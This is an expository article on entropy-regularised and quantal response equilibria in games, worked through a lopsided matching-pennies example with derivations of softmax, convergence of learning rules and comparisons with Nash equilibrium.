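# Regularised equilibria in games and why entropy regularisation makes learning easier to analyse

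## What does it mean to learn to play a game?

Game theory studies decisions whose outcome depends on what other people, firms or programs decide at the same time. Its standard prediction is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a regularised equilibrium, each player instead maximises their payoff plus a bonus for acting randomly, or minus a penalty for straying from a reference strategy. Economists use regularised equilibria to describe people who make mistakes. Computer scientists use them because many learning algorithms that cycle in the original game converge when the bonus is added. Both uses rely on a few ideas from ordinary game theory, which a game with two actions per player can illustrate.

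### Games, strategies and equilibria

A normal-form game consists of a finite set of players, a finite list of actions for each player, and a payoff function that gives every player a number for each combination of actions. The players choose simultaneously and may randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a pure strategy is one that puts all the probability on a single action. A player's mixed strategies form a simplex, which is a line segment for two actions and a triangle for three. Strategies in the interior of the simplex give every action a positive probability, while those on the boundary give at least one action probability zero.

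A player's expected payoff is their average payoff over all combinations of actions, weighted by the probability of each combination. If action a earns v(a) on average against the others' current strategies, then a mixed strategy x earns Σ x(a)v(a). This sum is linear in the player's own probabilities, which causes most of the difficulties that follow.

A best response is a strategy that earns the highest expected payoff given what the others do. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, called a profile (one strategy for each player) an equilibrium point when it "counters" itself, meaning that every player's strategy is a best response to the rest. Because expected payoff is linear in a player's own action probabilities, some pure action is always a best response, and a mixed strategy is a best response only if every action it uses earns the highest expected payoff.

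In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins exactly what the other loses. Von Neumann's minmax theorem states that it makes no difference which player announces a mixed strategy first. The resulting payoff is the value of the game, and every equilibrium gives the players this payoff. In other games, as Nash pointed out, different equilibria can give different payoffs. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) gives a short proof of the minmax theorem using a learning algorithm.

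The running example is a lopsided form of matching pennies. Each player shows heads (H) or tails (T), and the row player wins if the coins match. The table gives the row player's payoffs, and the column player receives the negative of each.

| | Column plays H | Column plays T |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays H | 3 | −1 |
| Row plays T | −1 | 1 |

*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) plots learning paths in a closely related game with payoffs 1, −1, −1 and 10.

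Let p be the row player's probability of H and q the column player's. For the row player, H earns 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1 and T earns −q + (1 − q) = 1 − 2q, so H is ahead by 6q − 2. For the column player the signs turn round, and H is behind by 6p − 2. Suppose now that q is above 1/3 in some equilibrium. The row player must then choose H for certain, to which the column player's only best response is T, so q is zero after all. If q is below 1/3, the row player chooses T, the column player answers with H, and q is one. That leaves q = 1/3, and the same argument gives p = 1/3. The row player's expected payoff at any pair of strategies is

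u(p, q) = 1/3 + 6(p − 1/3)(q − 1/3),

so the value of the game is 1/3.

In equilibrium, the row player shows heads only one time in three, even though heads carries the prize of 3, because p has to make the column player indifferent between heads and tails. The column player stands to lose those 3, and would stop showing heads altogether if the row player showed heads any more often.

Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. It is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, call it the exploitability gap and note that it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. At p = q = 1/2 in the running game, the row player earns 1/2 and could earn 1 by switching to H, while the column player loses 1/2 and could lose nothing by switching to T. Each could gain 1/2, so the exploitability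 is 1. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) averages the two gains instead of summing them, which would give 1/2 for the same pair, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable.

### The jump in best responses

Knowing the equilibrium is different from reaching it by responding to an opponent. The row player's best response is T with certainty at q = 0.332 and H with certainty at q = 0.334, although H is then better by only 0.004. At exactly q = 1/3, every p from 0 to 1 earns 1/3, so every strategy is a best response. The best response is therefore a set of strategies rather than a single strategy, with infinitely many members at q = 1/3 and one member at every other q. Nash described this as a "one-to-many mapping" and used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which allows for such mappings, to prove that equilibria exist.

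So the row player's own payoff gives them no incentive to keep p at 1/3. A row player who estimates q from data with any error will respond with pure H or pure T, and so will never play the equilibrium strategy. If both players respond to the other's last action, play cycles from HH to HT to TT to TH and back to HH forever. Each player then shows heads half the time, so even the long-run frequencies don't match the equilibrium.

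As a remedy, economists in the early 1950s proposed fictitious play, in which each player responds to the opponent's whole record of past actions. In zero-sum games, the frequencies of the players' actions then approach equilibrium, but each response still puts all the probability on one action. A rule could instead shift probability gradually towards the better action, and defining "gradually" requires a measure of randomness.

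### Entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence

The entropy of a mixed strategy x is

S(x) = −Σ x(a) log x(a),

with natural logarithms and with 0 log 0 counted as 0. It is zero for a pure strategy and largest for the uniform one, where it equals log n for n actions. The equilibrium strategy of the running game, (1/3, 2/3), has entropy 0.637; a fair coin has log 2, or 0.693.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one strategy is from another:

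KL(x‖y) = Σ x(a) log(x(a)/y(a)).

It is zero only when x and y are equal, and infinite when x uses an action to which y gives no probability. From the equilibrium strategy to the fair coin it is 0.057. In the other direction it is 0.059, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and the order of the arguments matters. When y is uniform the two notions come to the same thing, since KL(x‖y) is then log n − S(x): staying close to the uniform strategy and keeping entropy high are one aim. (In the example, 0.693 − 0.637 gives the 0.057, up to rounding.)

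### Learning in steps and in continuous time

A learning rule is a recipe for revising a mixed strategy as payoffs come in. The standard example is multiplicative weights, which researchers in several fields discovered independently, as Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, recount. The player starts by giving every action a weight of 1. In each round the player chooses an action with probability proportional to its weight, finds out what every action would have earned, and multiplies each weight by exp(ηv(a)), where η is the step size. Written for the strategy itself,

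x_{t+1}(a) = x_t(a) exp(ηv_t(a)) / Σ_b x_t(b) exp(ηv_t(b)).

This is the exponential version, also called Hedge. Arora and colleagues mostly use a linear factor, and costs instead of payoffs. The player starts with the uniform strategy, which has maximum entropy, and Arora and colleagues interpret this as complete ignorance. The entropy then falls as the player learns which actions are good.

In the running game, let both players start at 1/2 with η = 0.1. The row player finds that H would earn 1 and T nothing, and moves to p = 0.525. The column player finds that H would earn −1 and T nothing, and moves to q = 0.475. After another round, p = 0.546 and q = 0.446. The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Each round adds η(6q − 2) to the row player's log-odds and subtracts η(6p − 2) from the column player's. The row player's strategy therefore no longer jumps at q = 1/3. When q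 is just above 1/3, the row player moves slightly towards H, and when q is exactly 1/3, the row player does not move.

After many rounds, the strategy plays each action with probability proportional to the exponential of η times that action's total payoff so far. This is the softmax function, which is the solution of a problem with an entropy bonus, and it is why Arora and colleagues call the method a soft version of fictitious play. If one action stays ahead as the totals grow, the smoothing fades and the strategy approaches a pure one. The smoothing is part of the learning rule and does not change the game's payoffs.

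If the step size shrinks towards zero while the number of rounds grows to match, the path becomes a smooth curve, and differential equations take the place of the update. For the running game they are

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(6q − 2) and dq/dt = −q(1 − q)(6p − 2).

Biologists know this system as the replicator dynamics, a model of how the shares of competing types in a population evolve. *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) describes it as the continuous-time counterpart of multiplicative weights. Theorists often prove a result first in continuous time, where the algebra is cleaner, and then check whether it still holds for steps of finite size, since not every result does.

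### The average of play and the last iterate

Saying that such a rule finds the equilibrium can mean either that the average of play (the mean of all the strategies used so far) converges to it or that the last iterate (the strategy in use now) does.

A classical result guarantees that the players' average strategies in a two-player zero-sum game approach equilibrium if each player's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. A player's regret is the total payoff that the best fixed strategy would have earned in hindsight, minus the total the player earned. When the two players' regrets are added, the earned payoffs cancel because one player's gain is the other's loss. This leaves the sum of the best totals each player could have earned with a fixed strategy against the other's sequence of strategies. Because payoffs are linear, a fixed strategy earns the same total against that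 sequence as it would against the sequence's average played T times. The sum of the regrets is therefore T times the exploitability of the pair of averages, so exploitability approaches zero when regret grows more slowly than T. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, prove this identity between regret and exploitability for whole networks of zero-sum games.

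Multiplicative weights is such a rule. For losses between 0 and 1 and n actions, Freund and Schapire bound its regret per round over T rounds by √(2 log n/T) + (log n)/T, provided the player tunes the step size to T. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.012. Payoffs in the running game span 4 units, which multiplies the bound by 4, and exploitability adds the two players' regrets, so the exploitability of their average strategies is below 0.1.

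The guarantee does not cover the last iterate, and the log-odds show how far it can be from the average. In continuous time, the row player's log-odds change at the rate 6q − 2. Whenever p returns to its starting value, the total change is zero, so q has averaged exactly 1/3 over that period, however far it strayed. Play can therefore circle the equilibrium forever while its average converges to it, and Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that play does circle in games like this one. With a fixed step size, according to *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019), the average only gets within an error of order η of equilibrium, while day-to-day play moves away from it.

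Someone who only wants to solve the game can compute the average strategies and discard the individual iterates. But Cai and colleagues observe that the last iterate is what the players actually play, and an opponent who can see the current strategy will exploit it, whatever the average of past strategies. Last-iterate convergence means that the exploitability of the current pair of strategies goes to zero. Cai and colleagues want a bound that holds at every round, because if only the final round counted, the players could meet it by running any low-regret rule for T − 1 rounds and playing the average in round T.

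Requiring the current strategies to converge, rather than only their average, can slow learning. Fiegel and colleagues proved this for players who see only the payoff of the action they took and who cannot communicate. Learning slows because players are indifferent between their actions at equilibrium. As q approaches 1/3, the row player's two actions earn nearly the same, so the payoffs carry less and less information about which one is better.

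Even so, *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) describes a gradual shift of attention from averages to the last iterate. One practical reason is that strategies stored as neural networks are hard to average. A strategy in a small game is a table of probabilities, which is easy to average, but in a large game it is a network that computes probabilities from millions of parameters. Averaging the parameters does not average the strategies, even when there is only one parameter. For example, if a player stores only the log-odds of H, the values 0 and 4 stand for probabilities of 0.50 and 0.98. The average of those probabilities is 0.74, but the average log-odds of 2 stand for 0.88. Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, call averaging neural networks "intractable".

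There are ways round this problem, but they have drawbacks. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is a family of algorithms, best known from poker, in which the average strategy converges but the final one may not. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), which brought neural networks to CFR, keeps a memory of sampled strategies from all rounds and trains a second network to imitate their average, which adds approximation error. The alternative is to store the network from every round and draw one at random at the start of each game, which reproduces the average exactly but takes more disk space. *DREAM* (2020) describes the extra storage as a minor drawback, whereas the 2018 paper recommends the method only when the networks are small and the rounds few. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists both techniques among the drawbacks of methods that converge only on average.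 *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) still trains a separate network for the average strategy.

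## What is a regularised equilibrium?

Averaging turns the output of a cycling rule into an equilibrium but leaves the cycling alone. Another approach is to change the payoffs so that the best response no longer jumps. Suppose the other players' strategies give a player's actions the payoffs v(a). Instead of maximising the expected payoff Σ x(a)v(a), the player now chooses a mixed strategy x to maximise

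Σ x(a)v(a) − τh(x),

where the regulariser h is a continuous, strictly convex function of the player's own strategy, and the temperature τ > 0 sets its weight. Strict convexity means that a blend of two strategies carries a smaller penalty than the same blend of their penalties. The regularised payoff therefore has exactly one maximiser for any list of payoffs v. The choice map Q is the function that takes v to this maximiser.

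A profile is a regularised equilibrium if each player's strategy equals Q(v), where v is the player's payoffs given the others' strategies. This makes it a fixed point, since computing each player's payoffs from the profile and applying the choice maps gives the same profile. It is also an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the game with regularised payoffs. In that game, each player strictly prefers the equilibrium mixture to every other strategy, so players are no longer indifferent between strategies as they are in a mixed Nash equilibrium of the original game.

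With the added terms, the payoffs of a zero-sum game no longer sum to zero. Adding the opponent's penalty to each player's own payoff makes the sum zero again, and it changes nobody's behaviour because a player cannot influence the opponent's penalty. In the running game with an entropy bonus, the row player then maximises u(p, q) + τS(p) − τS(q) and the column player minimises it, where S(p) is the entropy of the strategy that shows heads with probability p.

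### From entropy to softmax

The standard regulariser is negative entropy, h(x) = Σ x(a) log x(a). To find its choice map, attach a multiplier μ to the condition that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each x(a) to zero:

v(a) − τ(log x(a) + 1) − μ = 0.

Rearranging gives log x(a) = v(a)/τ − (1 + μ/τ). The bracket is the same for every action, so x(a) is proportional to exp(v(a)/τ). Dividing by the total gives the softmax, or logit, function:

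Q(v)(a) = exp(v(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(v(b)/τ).

In an entropy-regularised equilibrium, every player gives every action a positive probability. The slope of entropy is infinite where an action's probability is zero, so a player can always improve their regularised payoff by giving an unused action a small probability.

The same result comes out without calculus. Let W(v) = τ log Σ_b exp(v(b)/τ). Then v(a) = τ log Q(v)(a) + W(v), and substituting this into the regularised payoff turns it into

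W(v) − τ KL(x‖Q(v)).

The divergence is zero only at x = Q(v), so softmax is the unique maximiser and W(v) is the payoff it achieves. Any other strategy loses exactly τ times its divergence from softmax.

Under softmax, action a is exp((v(a) − v(b))/τ) times as likely as action b, so at a given temperature τ their relative likelihood depends only on the gap between their payoffs. Temperature is measured in units of payoff, and an action that earns τ more than another is e, or about 2.7, times as likely. If a and b are the only actions, the probability of a is σ((v(a) − v(b))/τ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function.

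Unlike the smoothing in multiplicative weights, this smoothing never fades, because τ is part of the payoffs.

### The running game at different temperatures

Heads is ahead by 6q − 2 for the row player and by 2 − 6p for the column player. The entropy-regularised equilibrium therefore solves

p = σ((6q − 2)/τ) and q = σ((2 − 6p)/τ).

In the first equation p rises with q, and in the second q falls as p rises, so the two curves cross once. The crossing has no closed formula in general, but bisection finds it quickly.

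| τ | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Nash) | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.346 | 0.323 |
| 0.5 | 0.404 | 0.301 |
| 1 | 0.466 | 0.311 |
| 1.44 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.441 |
| ∞ | 0.500 | 0.500 |

We can check the row for τ = 1 directly. When q = 0.311, the row player earns 0.243 from heads and 0.379 from tails, and σ(−0.136) = 0.466, which is p. When p = 0.466, the column player earns −0.865 from heads and −0.068 from tails, and σ(−0.797) = 0.311, which is q.

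Both players have the same Nash strategy and the same entropy bonus, yet at low temperatures p rises and q falls. A player with an entropy bonus plays one action more often than another only if that action has a higher payoff. To play tails twice as often as heads, as at the Nash equilibrium, the player needs tails to earn τ log 2 more than heads. Tails earns more for the row player only when q is below 1/3, and more for the column player only when p is above 1/3. Setting each payoff gap to τ log 2 gives p ≈ 1/3 + 0.116τ and q ≈ 1/3 − 0.116τ, which at τ = 0.1 are 0.345 and 0.322.

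As the temperature rises further, the bonus starts to outweigh the payoffs and q turns back towards one half. It passes 1/3 at τ = 1/log 2, or about 1.44, where the row player is indifferent between heads and tails and plays each with probability 1/2. At higher temperatures, heads is the better action for the row player, so p rises above one half before falling back towards it.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe a "pull to center" in a coordination game where each player takes one action with probability 0.25 in the symmetric Nash equilibrium and about 0.4 in the regularised equilibrium at τ = 2.5. They add that other games show a pull towards the extremes. In the running game, the column player at first moves away from the centre because the row player's shift has lowered the expected payoff from heads.

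### Payoffs with random shocks

Economists arrived at softmax responses by two routes, the first of which did not involve entropy. Goeree and colleagues trace it to psychologists who asked people to judge which of two lights or sounds was more intense. People's answers followed the difference in intensity, but with some randomness when the difference was small. Economists turned this into the random-utility model, in which a person adds a random shock ε(a) to the payoff of each option a and chooses the option with the highest total.

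*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) puts such choosers into a game, and *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) gives the full definition. The other players' strategies determine a player's expected payoff v(a) from each action a. Random shocks with mean zero and a known distribution are added to these payoffs, and the player chooses the action with the highest total. The quantal response function gives the probability of choosing each action. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player's probabilities are the quantal responses to everyone else's, so players make errors but correctly anticipate how often the others make them.

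Softmax appears when the shocks are independent draws from an extreme-value distribution, for which P(ε ≤ z) = exp(−exp(−z/τ − γ)), with γ Euler's constant. Suppose action a has shock z, and let w = exp(−z/τ − γ). Action a then has a higher total payoff than action b with probability exp(−w exp((v(b) − v(a))/τ)). Multiplying these probabilities over all the other actions and averaging over z gives the integral of exp(−wR) for w from zero to infinity, where R = Σ_b exp((v(b) − v(a))/τ). The integral is 1/R, which is the softmax probability of a. The shocks have a standard deviation of about 1.28τ. Normally distributed shocks give the probit model, which has a similar S-shaped curve.

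Haile and colleagues mention that the shocks could be errors in working out expected payoffs, or real influences on payoffs that the modeller has left out. If each player privately knows their own shocks, and the shocks are independent across players, a quantal response equilibrium is an ordinary equilibrium of a game with private information, and no player is making a mistake.

This last reading, as Goeree and colleagues note, builds on work that John Harsanyi published in 1973. Harsanyi was trying to explain why players would randomise as a mixed equilibrium requires when they are indifferent between their actions. If each player's payoffs fluctuate slightly and only that player sees the fluctuation, the player almost always has one best action and takes it. The opponents cannot see the fluctuation, so to them the player seems to randomise. In the running game at τ = 1, the row player's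 expected payoff before the shocks is 0.136 higher for tails than for heads, and the shocks make heads the better action 46.6% of the time.

### Paying for precision

The second route uses control costs instead of shocks. Van Damme (1987), in *Control Costs*, supposed that players can make mistakes less likely by putting in more effort, so each player chooses how precisely to act by weighing the loss from mistakes against the effort of avoiding them. Van Damme asked which equilibria of an ordinary game survive as these costs become infinitesimal. Stahl (1990), in *Entropy control costs and entropic equilibria*, made the cost of controlling errors proportional to the resulting reduction in their entropy. Mattsson and Weibull (2000), in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, derived the logit formula from the effort of avoiding mistakes and gave axioms for the cost function that produces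 it.

Learning theory offers a different reason to randomise, as a precaution against an opponent who might exploit a predictable player. *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1995) studies a softmax form of fictitious play and proves that its regret per round stays small whatever the opponent does. *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) makes the precaution explicit by modelling a player who is unsure of the true payoffs and behaves as if a hostile Nature will lower the payoff of whatever the player chooses most often.

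Payoff shocks and precision costs can produce the same behaviour but imply different levels of welfare for the player. At q = 1/2, heads earns the row player 1 and tails earns nothing. With τ = 1, softmax plays heads with probability 0.731 under either interpretation. If the shocks are real payoffs, the player expects 1.313 from the better of the two totals, more than the 1 that heads alone offers, because the player can take advantage of favourable shocks. If precision is costly, the player averages 0.731 from the game but loses 0.111 for the reduction in entropy below a fair coin's, for a net payoff of 0.620. The two figures differ by log 2, whatever the player chooses. An analyst who sees only the player's choices in this game cannot determine which interpretation is correct.

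### Turning shocks into penalties

This agreement between the two stories is more than a peculiarity of the extreme-value distribution. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, proved that any random-utility model with reasonably smooth shocks has an equivalent deterministic penalty. Their Theorem 2.1 assumes that the vector of shocks has a strictly positive density, the same whatever the payoffs, and that the resulting choice probabilities C(v) are continuously differentiable. There is then a penalty V, defined on the interior of the simplex, such that

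C(v) = argmax over x of Σ x(a)v(a) − V(x).

V curves upwards in every direction within the simplex, and its slope becomes infinite at the boundary. The shocks need not be independent or have the same distribution for each action.

The proof starts from the fact that raising b's payoff lowers the probability of a exactly as fast as raising a's payoff lowers the probability of b. This holds because, when b's payoff rises slightly, the player switches from a to b only in draws where the two were almost tied for first place. If a's payoff had risen instead, the player would have switched from b to a in the same near-ties.

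Because of this symmetry, C is the gradient of a single function W, which economists already knew as the expected maximum of payoff plus shock. W is convex, and for extreme-value shocks it is τ log Σ exp(v(b)/τ), the function from the softmax derivation.

Hofbauer and Sandholm's new step was to take the Legendre transform of W, an operation that exchanges a convex function for another whose slope is the inverse of the first one's:

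V(x) = max over v of Σ x(a)v(a) − W(v).

Adding a constant to every payoff does not change the choice probabilities, so we can consider only payoffs that sum to zero. The slope of W maps payoffs to choice probabilities, so the slope of V maps those probabilities back to the payoffs that produce them. A player maximises Σ x(a)v(a) − V(x) by choosing x = C(v), where the slope of V equals v.

With two actions, the transform is ordinary integration. The slope of V at p is the payoff gap that would lead the player to choose the first action with probability p. For softmax this gap is τ log(p/(1 − p)), and integrating it gives τ(p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)), which is negative entropy times τ. Integrating the gap for normal shocks gives the penalty that produces probit choice. This is useful because the choice probabilities, otherwise awkward multiple integrals over the shocks, become the solution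 of a concave maximisation problem. Hofbauer and Sandholm used this to find Lyapunov functions for learning processes.

The converse fails. Hofbauer and Sandholm's counterexample is the logarithmic penalty V(x) = −Σ log x(a), whose choice map is x(a) = 1/(c − v(a)), with c chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. In any model with shocks, improving action b takes probability away from a, and it takes less when a third action k is better, because a and b are then less often the two leading candidates. The logarithmic penalty can violate this. The sign of the relevant second derivative is that of

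x(a) + x(b) + x(k) − Σ x³/Σ x²,

where the sums run over all actions. With only three actions the first three terms add up to one and the expression is positive. With four actions, three of them at 0.05 and the last at 0.85, it is 0.15 − 0.84, which is negative. No distribution of shocks can reproduce such choices. Penalties are thus the more general tool, at least among models in which the shocks simply add to the payoffs.

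The theorem also applies to only one fixed set of actions at a time. Fudenberg and colleagues found that when the set changes but each probability keeps the same cost function, some random-shock models have no equivalent cost model, and some cost models have no equivalent random-shock model. In one of their examples, the shocks are independent standard normal draws and the actions are either good or poor. Changing the set from two good actions and one poor one to one good action and six poor ones raises the probability of choosing a given good action from 0.4526 to 0.4574, but lowers the probability of choosing a given poor action from 0.0949 to 0.0904. An additive cost model cannot produce both changes, because in such a model changing the set must move the probabilities of all the remaining actions in the same direction. This matters little within one game, but the theorem does not justify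 applying a penalty fitted in a small game to a larger one.

### Other regularisers

Entropy is the usual penalty, but other penalties give noticeably different behaviour. The table shows four penalties at τ = 1. The middle column gives the probability of heads when heads earns 1 and tails earns nothing, and the last column gives the equilibrium of the running game.

| Regulariser h(x) | Response to a gap of 1 | Equilibrium (p, q) |
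|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy, Σ x log x | 0.731 | (0.466, 0.311) |
| Half the squared Euclidean norm, ½Σ x² | 1.000 | (0.400, 0.300) |
| Logarithmic barrier, −Σ log x | 0.618 | (0.525, 0.367) |
| KL(x‖ρ) with ρ = (1/3, 2/3) | 0.576 | (0.333, 0.333) |

The same τ smooths by a different amount in each row because the penalties have different curvatures. Compared with negative entropy, the logarithmic barrier has twice the curvature near a 50/50 mix of two actions, and the squared norm has half.

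For the squared norm, the choice map returns the point of the simplex nearest to v/τ. With two actions, the probability of the first is 1/2 + gap/(2τ), kept between 0 and 1, where gap is the first action's payoff minus the second's. A player with this penalty therefore stops playing the worse action once its payoff is lower by τ. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014), in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, use the squared norm as their standard example of a regulariser that is not steep, meaning that its slope stays finite at the boundary. Steepness affects whether an equilibrium must be interior.

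The logarithmic barrier has the opposite problem. It keeps a player trying actions that softmax would nearly abandon, which lowers the player's payoff considerably. If one of two actions has a payoff 10 lower than the other and τ = 1, a player using softmax chooses the worse action about once in 22,000 rounds, while a player using the barrier chooses it 9% of the time.

The last row of the table penalises distance from a reference policy ρ. The choice map becomes

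x(a) = ρ(a) exp(v(a)/τ) / Σ_b ρ(b) exp(v(b)/τ),

which is softmax with a head start for the actions that ρ favours. With a uniform ρ, the head starts cancel and ordinary softmax returns. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information-processing costs* (2013) uses this divergence as the cost of processing information. Ortega (2024), in *Why does every choice come with an entropy tax?*, describes it as a tax on moving from what one initially believed to what one chooses after deliberation.

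The reference ρ can matter as much as the temperature. Players never choose an action to which ρ gives zero probability, however high its payoff. If every player playing ρ is a Nash equilibrium, as in the table, it is also a regularised equilibrium at every temperature, because a player who deviates can't raise their payoff and incurs a penalty.

### One idea under several names

Separate fields developed these tools, and their vocabularies overlap. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm list several equivalent terms. McKelvey and Palfrey's "quantal response function" maps payoffs to choice probabilities. Fudenberg and Levine's "smooth best response" and Hofbauer and Sandholm's "perturbed best response" refer to the full map from the opponents' strategies to the player's own. Game theorists' penalty or control cost is called a regulariser in online learning and, with small technical differences, a Bregman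 function in convex analysis. Usage is still mixed, and *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives both "quantal" and "regularized" as names for the best-response operator. "Entropy-regularised equilibrium" and "logit quantal response equilibrium" mean the same thing, usually abbreviated to QRE.

"Quantal response equilibrium" without the word "logit" can also cover other response rules. Goeree and colleagues include responses based on a ratio rule from the psychologist Duncan Luce, in which an action's probability is its payoff divided by the sum of all the payoffs. This rule fails when payoffs are negative, as some are in the running game, and adding a constant to every payoff changes its predictions. It also cannot be derived from additive shocks or from a penalty on the strategy. Hofbauer and Sandholm showed that if each action's probability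 is proportional to a weight that increases with its own payoff, only exponential weights can be derived from such shocks or such a penalty. The symmetry in their theorem forces the weight to grow at a rate proportional to itself, which only an exponential function does.

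## How does it differ from a Nash equilibrium?

At a QRE, unlike at a Nash equilibrium, a player can usually gain by switching to another strategy, because softmax keeps some probability on actions that earn less than the best one. The temperature limits the size of this gain.

### What a player can still gain

Let x be a player's strategy at a QRE, v the payoffs of that player's actions against the others' strategies, and y any alternative strategy. Since x maximises the regularised payoff,

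Σ y(a)v(a) + τS(y) ≤ Σ x(a)v(a) + τS(x).

A player who switches from x to y in the original game therefore gains at most τ(S(x) − S(y)). With n actions, entropy lies between 0 and log n, so the player can never gain more than τ log n by switching.

The argument works for any finite game, zero-sum or not. *Beyond Strict Competition* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) proves a version for players with different temperatures, using the highest temperature and the largest number of actions for everyone.

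In the running game, the bound is 0.693τ for each player, which gives a bound of 1.386τ on exploitability. With two actions, a player's gain is the gap between their payoffs times the probability of the worse action. At τ = 1, this is 0.136 × 0.466, or 0.063, for the row player and 0.797 × 0.311, or 0.248, for the column player.

| τ | Row player's gain | Column player's gain | Exploitability | Bound |
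|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.046 | 0.139 |
| 0.5 | 0.079 | 0.127 | 0.206 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.248 | 0.311 | 1.386 |
| 1.44 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.000 |
| 5 | 0.301 | 0.526 | 0.827 | 6.931 |

The true figures are far below the bound, and the softmax formulas explain why. Each action's payoff is v(a) = τ log x(a) + W(v), and the player's average payoff is W(v) − τS(x). If a* is the best action, the gain from switching to it is exactly

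τ(S(x) − log(1/x(a*))).

The bound ignores the second term, so it is larger than the expression can ever be. With two actions, the expression is at most 0.28τ and the bound is 0.69τ. With a thousand actions, the expression can reach 4.42τ and the bound is 6.91τ, so the bound is proportionally closer to the maximum in the larger game.

Strategies can be far from a Nash equilibrium even when each player would gain little by changing them. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name an amount and both receive the lower one, except that the player who named more pays a fixed sum to the other. Slightly undercutting the opponent is always worthwhile, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to name the minimum. But Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, point out that in some versions of the game the logit equilibrium puts almost all the probability near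 the maximum. When the transfer is small, a player loses little by naming too much, and even less if the opponent is also likely to name a high amount.

Exploitability also has to be computed with the original payoffs, because every QRE has an exploitability of zero in the regularised game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) recommends this. Regularised payoffs can also make a better strategy look worse. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, three actions earn 1, 0.5 and 0. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 raises the softmax strategy's average original payoff from 0.66 to 0.997, but reduces its regularised payoff from 1.680 to 1.001 because the entropy bonus shrinks.

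### Dominated actions

An action is strictly dominated if some other action earns more whatever the opponents do. A Nash equilibrium never uses such an action, but a QRE always does. If b earns at least δ less than a in every case, softmax plays b at most exp(−δ/τ) times as often as a, and therefore

x(b) ≤ 1/(1 + exp(δ/τ)).

For δ = 1, the limit is 27% at τ = 1 and about one in 22,000 at τ = 0.1.

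These mistakes can change the outcome for everyone. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. If the opponent cooperates with probability c, defecting earns 1 + c more than cooperating. At τ = 1, the equilibrium condition c = σ(−(1 + c)) gives c = 0.227, and each player averages 1.63, compared with 1 at the Nash equilibrium. An analyst looking for Nash equilibria can first delete strictly dominated actions without losing any equilibria. In the regularised game, this would delete cooperation and reduce each player's payoff to 1.

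### A player's own payoffs

In a mixed Nash equilibrium of a two-by-two game, each player's mixture has to make the opponent indifferent, so it depends on the opponent's payoffs and not on the player's own. Suppose the row player's prize for matching on heads rises from 3 to 9, while the column player still loses only 3. The game is no longer zero-sum, and the row player's expected payoff is now 12q − 2 higher from heads than from tails. At the new Nash equilibrium, the row player's probability of heads, p, is still 1/3, but the column player's, q, has fallen from 1/3 to 1/6.

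At a QRE, raising the row player's payoff for heads changes what both players do. With τ = 1, the row player's probability of heads, p, rises from 0.466 to 0.574 because heads pays more. The column player's probability of heads, q, falls from 0.311 to 0.191 because the row player shows heads more often.

Goeree and colleagues prove this own-payoff effect for a version of the running game in which a variable X replaces the 3 in the row player's payoffs and the column player wins or loses 1. The row player's p rises with both q and X, while the column player's q falls as p rises. If X increased and p did not, q would not fall. But a larger X with q at least as high must raise p, so p must increase with X.

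This proof works for any regular response function, not just softmax. In the paper, "regular" means that the function is smooth, gives every action positive probability, makes an action more likely when its payoff rises, and makes better actions more likely than worse ones. Laboratory experiments have found the same effect in people's choices.

### Units of payoff

Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive constant leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged but changes a QRE, unless τ is multiplied by the same constant, because softmax depends on v/τ. Multiplying every payoff in the running game by ten at τ = 1 has the same effect as lowering τ to 0.1, so p moves from 0.466 to 0.346. The same temperature can therefore describe quite different amounts of noise in different games.

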